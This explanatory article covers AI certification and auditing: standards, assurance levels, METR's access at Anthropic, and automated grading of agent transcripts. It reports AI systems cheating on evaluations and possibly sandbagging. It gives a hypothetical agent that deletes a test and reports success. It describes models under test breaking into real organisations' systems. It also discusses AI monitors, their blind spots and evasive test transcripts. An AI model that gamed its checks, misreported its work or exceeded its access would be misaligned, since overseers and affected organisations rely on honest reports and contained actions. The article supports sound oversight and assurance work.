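# The cost and design of AI certification and verification

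## What is AI certification, and who takes part in it?

In AI certification, someone other than the maker of an AI system checks stated claims about it and vouches for the result. The idea comes from older industries. Laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them, and auditors examine company accounts that investors cannot easily check themselves. People who buy, regulate or insure AI also have difficulty checking claims about it, because developers keep many details of their systems confidential.

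Standards bodies write requirements, developers supply evidence, assessors examine it, and accreditors supervise the assessors. Governments and customers decide how much to rely on a certificate. As of December 2026, companies can be certified to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how they manage AI. Certification of AI systems themselves is less settled, and the international guidance for it is still a draft.

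### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write technical standards together. ISO/IEC (2020) use "conformity assessment" as the general term for showing that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. EU law uses the same term for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale.

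To see how these terms differ, suppose a software company sells a model that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A standard requires the model to shortlist women at a rate at least 90% of the rate for men (a threshold invented for this example).

An evaluation measures what the system can do or how it behaves. For example, an evaluator might run the model on 10,000 old applications and count the men and women it shortlists. The result is a number, say 93%, but that number alone doesn't show whether the model is good enough.

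Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If the company advertises that version 3 of its model reached 93%, a verifier reruns the test or goes through the logs. ISO/IEC use the word for past events and existing results. For claims about future use, they use a weaker term, validation, which confirms only that a claim is plausible. An assessor can therefore verify last spring's score, but can at most validate the claim that the model will treat next year's applicants fairly. Computer scientists also use the term formal verification for something much stricter, a mathematical proof that a program has some property.

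In an audit, the auditor uses tests, records and interviews to judge how far a system or company meets requirements written beforehand. An independent assessor may then certify the model, which means formally stating in writing that it meets the standard. Accreditation is a formal statement by an authoritative body that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular line of work.

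People in the field use these words differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count both evaluation and verification as parts of an audit. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" only for a check on outcomes, usually after release, and prefer "assurance" for a review that also covers how developers built the system. Companies also confuse certification with accreditation. Workday (2025), which sells human-resources software, announced that it had earned two "accreditations" for its AI governance programme. One was a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and the other was an independent attestation that its practices align with a US government risk framework. Neither was an accreditation in ISO's terms, because both concerned Workday's own practices rather than its competence to assess those of others.

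### From standard to certificate

The chain for the hiring model starts with a standard and a scheme. A scheme is a set of rules for what assessors will examine, against which requirements and by what method. Its owner can be a government, a trade association or a certification body. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early working draft of guidance for such schemes, lists what the owner has to specify: the system's intended purpose, its inputs and outputs, the stages of its life that the scheme covers, and the properties to assess. The draft includes 25 candidate properties, from accuracy to verifiability. Early readers objected that assessing all of them would take too long, and the drafters answered that scheme owners would probably pick a small number. A hiring scheme might cover only accuracy and bias.

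The developer then gathers evidence, such as test results, a description of the training data, complaints from applicants and a record of who approved each release. The assessor samples this material, repeats some of the developer's tests or runs new ones, and interviews staff. ISO/IEC treat the next three steps as separate: reviewing whether the evidence is adequate, deciding whether it demonstrates conformity (it may not), and issuing the statement.

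If the decision is yes, the 2024 draft recommends that the certificate identify the exact system, its intended uses and users, any unsuitable uses, the dated requirements it met and an expiry date. A careful certificate for the hiring model might cover only version 3, used on English-language applications for office jobs, and expire after twelve months. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

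ISO writes standards but leaves certification to outside assessors, which may seek accreditation. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private assessors, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). Britain's accreditation body is UKAS, and BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page describes BSI as the first assessor with UKAS accreditation to certify organisations to the AI management standard. Accreditors typically audit their assessors every year and can withdraw accreditation, as DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* explains. But accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification*, a guide from IAF, the former international forum of accreditors, so a buyer who sees a certificate still has to find out whether anyone supervises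 the assessor that issued it.

The certificate also needs repeated checks, called surveillance, to stay valid. Suppose the developer replaces the language model inside its product five months after certification, and a new test shows that the women's shortlisting rate is 84% of the men's. The assessor can suspend the certificate while the developer repairs the fault, restrict it to the uses that still pass, or withdraw it.

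### Self-assessment and third-party assessment

The developer could have done all the testing itself and published the result. ISO/IEC call such a statement a declaration, and reserve "certification" for a statement by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. An employer who tests the model before buying it is a second party, because it has an interest as a user. If the developer hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, the consultant's work still counts as self-assessment, not third-party assessment.

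Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to distrust self-assessment. Developers do not fully understand the risks their systems create outside the company, and they judge whether a product is safe enough to release while under commercial pressure to release it. Brundage and colleagues also point to outside tests by the British and American government AI institutes, which found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

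Outside assessors have a different problem, which is that they may see only what the developer gives them. The developer knows what is in the training data and which tests it ran and dropped. A third-party certificate can therefore leave open whether the assessor saw enough, while a self-declaration leaves open whether the developer was honest and competent. The law does not always require an outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk employment systems follow an internal-control procedure with no external assessor.

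### Product certificates and management-system certificates

A product certificate covers an AI system itself, such as a hiring model, while a management-system certificate covers the company's policies, division of responsibility, and routines for finding and correcting faults. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and a single certificate can cover many AI systems. According to FairNow (2025), a vendor of AI governance tools, the recruitment company Cielo sought certification to strengthen its governance of more than 50 AI systems, some of them other firms' tools used in its hiring process.

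That breadth is efficient, but it is also the weakness. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* gives the clearest official statement of the limit. It states that ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management, sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products, and that a certificate does not guarantee that every product will conform. The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 42001, which shares its basic structure with ISO 9001. Some experts who commented on the 2024 ISO/IEC draft went further, objecting that a company with a management system sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what others would accept. Others thought that certifying both the AI system and the company behind it would be the strongest arrangement.

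Workday has had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since June 2025, and it is being sued over its screening software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal case, job applicants allege that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. A judge refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). Workday contests the claims, and in November it asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, including the more than 15,000 who have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The allegations remain unproven, and the certificate is weak evidence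 either way. The assessor examined a governance programme, which is a separate question from whether a given tool ranked older applicants lower.

A product certificate would come closer to answering that question but would not settle it. Workday told the court that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, so a test of the standard configuration might be little evidence of what happened at a particular employer. A product certificate also does not prove anything about properties the scheme doesn't cover, uses outside the certificate's scope, later versions of the product, or the company's readiness to act when something goes wrong.

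ISO/IEC 42007, which is still being drafted, will give guidance for certifying AI systems as products. DIN, the German standards body, lists an August 2026 draft that is open for public comment until 3 November (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027. A related proposal, on which ISO/IEC (2026) closed voting in July, would standardise how to describe an AI system for assessment, including where its boundaries lie. Assessors can certify AI systems in the meantime, but without a shared framework, two certificates with similar titles may rest on quite different checks.

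### Why AI is harder to certify than a fixed product

To test a ladder, by comparison, a laboratory loads it with a set weight and checks whether it bends too far. The laboratory can reasonably expect the next ladder from the same factory to behave the same way. A ladder also has one main use and does not change after the sale.

The hiring model has many uses. One customer ranks nurses with it and another ranks accountants, in a different country and with different settings. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to measure. A small change in the wording of an application can also change an applicant's ranking, and a system built on a language model may give different answers to the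 same question. A test of the model therefore gives a rate over many trials, with some uncertainty, whereas a test of the ladder gives a plain pass or fail.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold, and combining three kinds of re-check: periodic deep reviews, reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring. It is hard for scheme owners to decide how large a change should trigger a new assessment, and the 2024 ISO/IEC text includes the comment "Not sure how to tackle this" on that question.

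The lack of agreed pass marks may be the most fundamental of these problems, because more testing does not solve it. Kim and colleagues observe that many existing approaches lack concrete standards for judging an AI system. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A model that makes no mistakes shortlists all the qualified applicants and no one else, which is 40% of the women and 50% of the men. The ratio between those rates is 80%, so the model fails the invented 90% rule. It would pass a rule that compared error rates. Someone has to choose between the two rules before an assessor can certify anything, and that choice is partly political.

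### Fixed and running costs

Fixed costs are the one-time costs of building a test, a standard or an institution. Running costs recur with each assessment or each year. Different parties pay the two kinds of cost.

| Who pays | Fixed costs | Running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Setting up records, test data and a management system | Assessors' fees, surveillance audits, re-tests after updates |
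| Assessor | Building test methods, training staff, first accreditation | Staff time on each assessment, yearly accreditation audits |
| Government | Helping to write standards, founding an accreditor or regulator | Supervising assessors, handling complaints, enforcement |
| Customer | Learning what a certificate covers, setting purchasing rules | Higher product prices, checks on its own configuration |

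The party that pays first often passes the cost on. Assessors recover the cost of accreditation through the fees they charge developers, and developers recover those fees through product prices when competition allows.

The standards themselves are cheap to buy. ISO (2025) sells ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, for 159 Swiss francs. Meeting the requirements is expensive, and much of that expense recurs. *ISO 42001 explained*, by the certification body DQS, describes a two-stage initial audit followed by periodic surveillance for as long as the company keeps its certificate.

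As certification spreads, developers can share the cost of building a test, but each still pays to run it. Suppose a bias test for hiring models costs $200,000 to build and $5,000 to run (both figures are made up). If one developer uses it, the first assessment costs $205,000. If forty developers share it, each pays $10,000. A developer who releases a new version every month and re-tests each one would still spend $60,000 a year on runs alone. Running costs also rise with the confidence that customers demand, which is why Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level, a four-step scale. The 2024 ISO/IEC text discourages new schemes that overlap with old ones, since the expense of obtaining and maintaining several similar certificates can keep firms out of a market while adding little or no value.

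## What must an assessor see and check before vouching for an AI system?

What an assessor has to see depends on what the certificate will claim. An assessor can check that a chatbot refuses to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) by asking for it in thousands of different ways through the same interface that customers use. But to check that the company isn't running a more dangerous model on its own computers, the assessor needs access to the company's internal systems.

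Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier AI (models at or near the current limit of capability) had only black-box access, meaning they could see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals, and grey-box access falls between the two.

### How a sound finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it were about the whole. Suppose an auditor sends a company's public chatbot 5,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refuses all of them. That finding is correct, but it covers only the safest model the company has. The company's engineers use a version of the same model that doesn't refuse, because they need it to test their own defences, and this version can run commands on the company's network. Anyone who steals an engineer's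 password can get the help that the public chatbot refuses to give.

Judging a developer by its public model alone is an abstraction error called portfolio blindness. Frontier developers run many models at once, including early versions, internal research models and special builds for single customers, and the public one may be the best behaved.

The public product can also become less safe while the model stays the same, which is known as configuration drift. For example, a month after the audit, the company might connect its chatbot to a tool that runs code, or loosen a filter for paying customers.

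Safe parts can combine into an unsafe product. A model may refuse to write a complete piece of malware but still write all its components if a program splits the job into ten harmless-looking requests. Strong controls can also keep the risk low when the model itself has worrying tendencies.

Finally, a company may guard its public interface well but poorly protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

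Two exercises in 2026 found new vulnerabilities in the systems around AI models, which tests of the models alone would have missed. METR's *Updates*, the news page of a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, lists both. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI.

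Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. This is convincing for claims about a frontier developer's overall risk, but less so for narrow claims. An employer who wants to know whether a hiring model treats men and women alike, for example, doesn't need an inventory of the developer's research models, as long as the certificate clearly states its limited scope.

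### What each kind of access adds

The obvious way to keep auditors from missing differences between versions of a model is to give them access to several versions. An auditor who can compare the public chatbot with the engineers' version will see which protections the engineers' version lacks.

Testing a version without safeguards shows an auditor how much the system's safety depends on them. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. The auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answers. With the filter off, the model gives useful help in 60 cases. The filter is the only protection in those cases, so the auditor can spend the remaining time attacking it. If the model had been useless in all 100 cases, a broken filter would matter much less.

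An assessor can use logs of training and testing to find results that the company left out. For example, the company may report that its model failed a safety test 2% of the time, while the logs show five runs of the test, four of them with failure rates between 6% and 9%. The assessor may also find that the test questions ended up in the training data, which would make a good score weak evidence that the model is safe.

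Compute records show how a company used its chips. Suppose its data centres could supply 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and its declared training runs and products account for 80 million. The other 20 million may be idle time or bad bookkeeping, or the company may have used them to train a model it didn't mention. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an innocent gap suggests the company doesn't fully understand its own activities. They also concede that this accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors will often have to take a company's figures on trust.

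Records of internal decisions let the auditor check whether a company follows its own rules. If the policy requires the head of safety to approve every release, the auditor can pull the files on the last ten releases and look for ten approvals. Staff interviews add what the files omit. For example, an engineer might explain that the head of safety usually gets the form an hour before launch. The auditor then has reason to be more sceptical of the company's other paperwork.

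Even then, the auditor may not have seen everything. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Standards for financial audits already provide for this.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues arrange these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, favorable or not, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The table gives the main features of each level. A safety case, listed in the second row, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

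| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Runs private tests for dangerous abilities; tries some attacks; interviews key staff about who is responsible for what |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; safety cases; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeats a sample of the company's tests; attacks the system at length; looks for deliberate underperformance; confirms that the audited model is the one in use |
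| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full compute accounts; internal messages about safety | Monitors continuously; studies the models' internals; reviews major decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to buildings and staff | Sends in several independent teams; inspects without warning; attacks the verification tools themselves |

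At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and will learn about the engineers' version in the example above only if someone mentions it. An AAL-1 audit can also miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count such a short engagement as an audit.

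An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor would typically report having reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this product. Interviews would probably reveal the engineers' version if the auditor's sample included the team that uses it. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it can't reliably expose secret training runs or a long effort to hide something, because the auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceptive.

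AAL-3 requires much less of that trust. Every activity is in scope by default, and the compute accounts should reveal any large training run that the company did not declare. The auditor could therefore state that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. An AAL-3 audit can still miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring software itself. AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports.

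AAL-4 is for situations in which the company, or a government behind it, might cheat with great skill and resources. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that such audits could one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. The auditor would confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on adapting its models for dangerous uses, relying partly on records that the hardware authenticates. An unforeseen evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still defeat the checks.

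The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where the auditor starts looking for deliberate deception as well as mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't recommend the top level for everyone, partly because each level costs more than the one below it.

### How auditors can see secrets without leaking them

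A developer that opens its files to an auditor risks losing trade secrets, and leaked model weights could give criminals a dangerous system. A similar problem arises when one company considers buying another, so the buyer's advisers often study the target's confidential data in a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space. The people who work there, called the clean team, take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest using clean rooms and clean teams for AI audits, along with on-site work, monitored company laptops, and splitting an audit so that no single team sees everything.

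The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train the model to pass. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, can in principle hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 those trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. On-site work has progressed further because it needs no new technology.

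Assessors are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed, but failed. METR believes neither incident leaked sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

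An assessor that works with several developers would be an especially attractive target for attackers, so there is a good argument for keeping each developer's secrets on that developer's own machines. In *The Launch of AVERI*, a post about the nonprofit he co-founded to promote AI auditing, Brundage asked whether auditors should use the developer's laptops for this reason. But the developer may be able to watch what an auditor does on such a laptop, so it protects the developer's secrets better than the auditor's.

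### METR's access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

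*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest account of METR's access to Anthropic outside the company's own announcement. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices, and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

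This goes well beyond what METR had a year earlier. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read an unredacted copy and an internal critique, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Some reviews continued on narrower terms after the announcement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

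The most informative results so far are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. In August the company had reported publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Although the public statement wasn't false, only someone who had read both versions could see how much the wording mattered.

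METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagrees with Anthropic on a more consequential question, whether the models the company had in mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The review finds it plausible that they had, but accepts that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. This assessment is therefore a poor test of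 the announced terms, and later ones will show whether the narrower categories allow assessors to publish more evidence.

Of the four levels, the arrangement is closest to AAL-2. The team has internal documents and can question staff, and its presence inside the company resembles the continuing oversight of AAL-3. But AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors, an oversight body, and authority to examine any system or decision, which is stronger than access the company grants voluntarily. Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it won't simply approve what it is shown, but it can't compel the company to act on them.

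### When a certificate should expire

Much of what METR examined in October will soon be out of date, as the company trains new models and changes the software around them. A fixed expiry date works badly because an important change may come a week after the audit or not for a year. Brundage and colleagues want explicit conditions attached to each finding. These would include the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes. When it made an important change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete.

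The invented chatbot's certificate might cover version 3 with a particular filter and no ability to run code. If the company adds a code-running tool, the finding about cyberattacks no longer holds, because the auditor never tested that combination. A finding about how the company stores its weights could stand until the next periodic review. Brundage and colleagues suggest holding these reviews once or twice a year for matters that change slowly, such as security and governance.

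Aviation already requires an organisation to apply for an amendment if a change means it no longer meets the requirements of its approval. AI companies change their products far more often, so the size of change that triggers a review matters a lot. If the threshold is too low, the certificate will almost always be under review.

With a high threshold, an auditor can miss a large change that builds up over several small updates. Suppose that a drop of two percentage points in the chatbot's refusal rate triggers a review, and that each of ten updates lowers the rate by half a point. No single update triggers a review, but together they lower the rate by five points. The auditor can avoid this by comparing each update with the version that passed the audit instead of the previous version.

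### How far to trust the scale

The levels come from a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and nobody has validated them as a scale. The paper has 48 authors from AI safety groups, universities and companies, including three from METR, but it states that those other than the lead author don't necessarily endorse all of its claims. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches. In his post on AVERI, Brundage writes that the paper "provides only a vision" and that real auditing standards need much more detail. One test would be to give two teams the same access to the same company and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of agreement but don't report any measurements.

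The scale also gives one number for several things that can vary separately, so readers can't tell from it whether an audit had deep access but weak independence, or the reverse. METR's work at Anthropic, for example, came closer to AAL-3 in access than in authority. A certificate that reported access, independence and duration separately would be harder to summarise but would mislead fewer readers.

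The paper's forecasts have been partly correct. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Access improved on roughly that schedule when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluators had received, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

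Standard methods have developed more slowly. METR described that exercise as a process with "no established template". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of auditing and verification lags behind the discussion of it. Companies rarely make precise, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

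METR's November assessment supports Cotra. Even with extensive private data, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The problem predates this access. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. More access can help an auditor see that an argument is weak, but the auditor still can't measure something if no method for measuring it exists yet.

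The forecasts for the upper levels can't be judged yet. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The AAL-3 date looks optimistic, because early 2027 is only weeks away and AAL-3 requires accredited auditors and an oversight body, which is far more than a six-person team from one nonprofit.

### A prototype for ordinary AI systems

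The assurance levels say how deeply to look, but they contain few of the questions an assessor would actually ask. Kim and colleagues, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, have built a prototype that supplies such questions for AI systems of all kinds. It has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life
- a set of interview questions for each of those people
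- a rubric for scoring the system against good practice
- a template for the final report, with recommendations for improvement

For the hiring model in the previous section, the assessor would use the chart to find out who chose the training data, ask that person how they chose it, and score both the answer and the data. The assessor would also interview people whom technical auditors tend to overlook, such as the recruiters who use the model and the applicants it ranks.

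The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems, a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts about the prototype. They report that it found problems specific to each system and was usable in both organisations, but that assessors need flexibility in how they apply it and have to choose the right point in a system's development to use it.

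This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers ran both trials themselves, so the trials show little about how well an outside assessor would do, and six interviews can show only whether the approach seems sensible to people in the field. Kim and colleagues say larger and longer studies are necessary. They also don't try to show that companies with better procedures produce better systems, which is one reason their rubric scores a system's results as well as the process behind it.

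## How much of the checking can be automated?

Software can give an AI system thousands of test tasks overnight, and other AI models can mark the results. People still write the tasks, decide what counts as a failure and read suspicious cases. How much more an assessor can safely automate depends on how often the AI markers are wrong and whether the system behaves in tests as it does in normal use.

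### An automated evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, doesn't mislead users about whether its work succeeded. The assessor first turns the claim into tasks, perhaps 500 coding jobs, some of them impossible, such as making a program pass two tests that contradict each other. An honest agent would report that it failed at the impossible jobs, while a less honest one might delete one of the tests and report success. The rest should be ordinary jobs, because otherwise an agent that always reported failure would get a perfect score.

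Next, the assessor runs the agent on each job 20 times in a sandbox, an environment with copies of the necessary files and no connection to real systems. Software saves a transcript of everything the agent writes and does in each run, so the assessor ends up with 10,000 transcripts.

An ordinary program can check whether the finished code passes its tests, but not whether the agent's last message to the user was misleading. For that, the assessor uses an AI grader, a language model with written instructions on what to look for. The grader flags suspicious transcripts, and people read those.

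The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, open-source software that handles much of this routine. In June 2026 AISI announced that it was also releasing parts of the research software behind its own evaluations. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used Inspect to test how well AI models solve 39 hacking challenges. Each model got a sandbox with a command line and had to find a hidden string of characters. Inspect stopped any run that went over a spending cap. Because a program could compare the submitted string with the correct one, the researchers needed no AI grader. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the challenges for about $42 in model fees, excluding infrastructure and analysts' review time.

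The scores still needed interpretation. Claude Fable 5 got zero because it refused all 117 attempts before trying anything. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this to a safety filter and don't treat it as evidence that the model can't hack. A score can also be too high, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have an ability it never demonstrated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

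The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test broke into another company's systems, showed that test environments need securing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of the work.

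### Two-stage testing

Reading 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time work. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed splitting testing into two stages. In the first, companies run a very fast, broad automated test on their own systems. The test errs towards false alarms so that it misses as little as possible. If it finds a potential problem, a more thorough test follows, probably with human experts trying to draw out the dangerous behaviour.

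It makes sense to tolerate false alarms in the first stage because the experts can dismiss them in the second, while nobody rechecks the cases that the first stage misses. Anthropic also wanted companies to do practice runs to find out whether the tests work and whether a third party can validate them. That validation is essential because an assessor who sees only the flagged cases has to trust the company's screen for everything else.

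Suppose that 50 of the coding agent's 10,000 transcripts are bad, meaning that the agent misled the user. The grader catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, so it flags 45 bad transcripts and 199 good ones. People spend about 41 hours reading these 244 transcripts, and the five bad ones that the grader missed get through. The grader classifies about 98% of all transcripts correctly, but fewer than one in five of the transcripts it flags is bad, because good transcripts are so much more common than bad ones.

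| Situation | Bad transcripts | Share of bad ones caught | Share of good ones flagged | Transcripts people read | Bad ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 90% | 2% | 244 | 5 |
| A worse grader | 50 | 70% | 5% | 533 | 15 |
| A rarer problem | 10 | 90% | 2% | 209 | 1 |
| A grader tuned to miss little | 50 | 98% | 10% | 1,044 | 1 |

With the worse grader, people read more than twice as much and still miss three times as many bad transcripts. When the problem is rarer, the amount of reading hardly falls, because almost all of it was of false alarms. Only nine of the 209 flagged transcripts are then bad, and reviewers who see so few real cases may start to skim. The setup in the last row is closest to what Anthropic proposed. It catches four of the five missed cases but takes about 174 hours of reading instead of 41.

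In a real evaluation, nobody knows the figures in the last column. Suppose that, in the first example, people also read a random 500 of the 9,756 transcripts that the grader didn't flag. They would have about a 77% chance of finding none of the five bad ones, and might wrongly conclude that the grader misses nothing. Assessors can learn more by planting transcripts they already know to be bad and counting how many the grader flags. The planted transcripts have to be as subtle as real bad ones, or the grader will look better than it is. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a similar test set from May 2026, SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of evasive transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors.

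### Two-stage screening in practice

Anthropic has since used two-stage screening on a large scale, in a slightly different form from the one it proposed. In July 2026, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

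Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that that scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

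In the 2024 proposal, the second stage would probably have involved human experts. At ten minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 700 years of full-time work, so an AI model was the only practical choice. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and a reviewer that shares a model's blind spots could miss the same things the model does. Even a perfect grader would not have prevented the first scan's failure, because the relevant transcripts never reached the grader. An assessor therefore needs to check what went into a scan as well as how well the scan worked.

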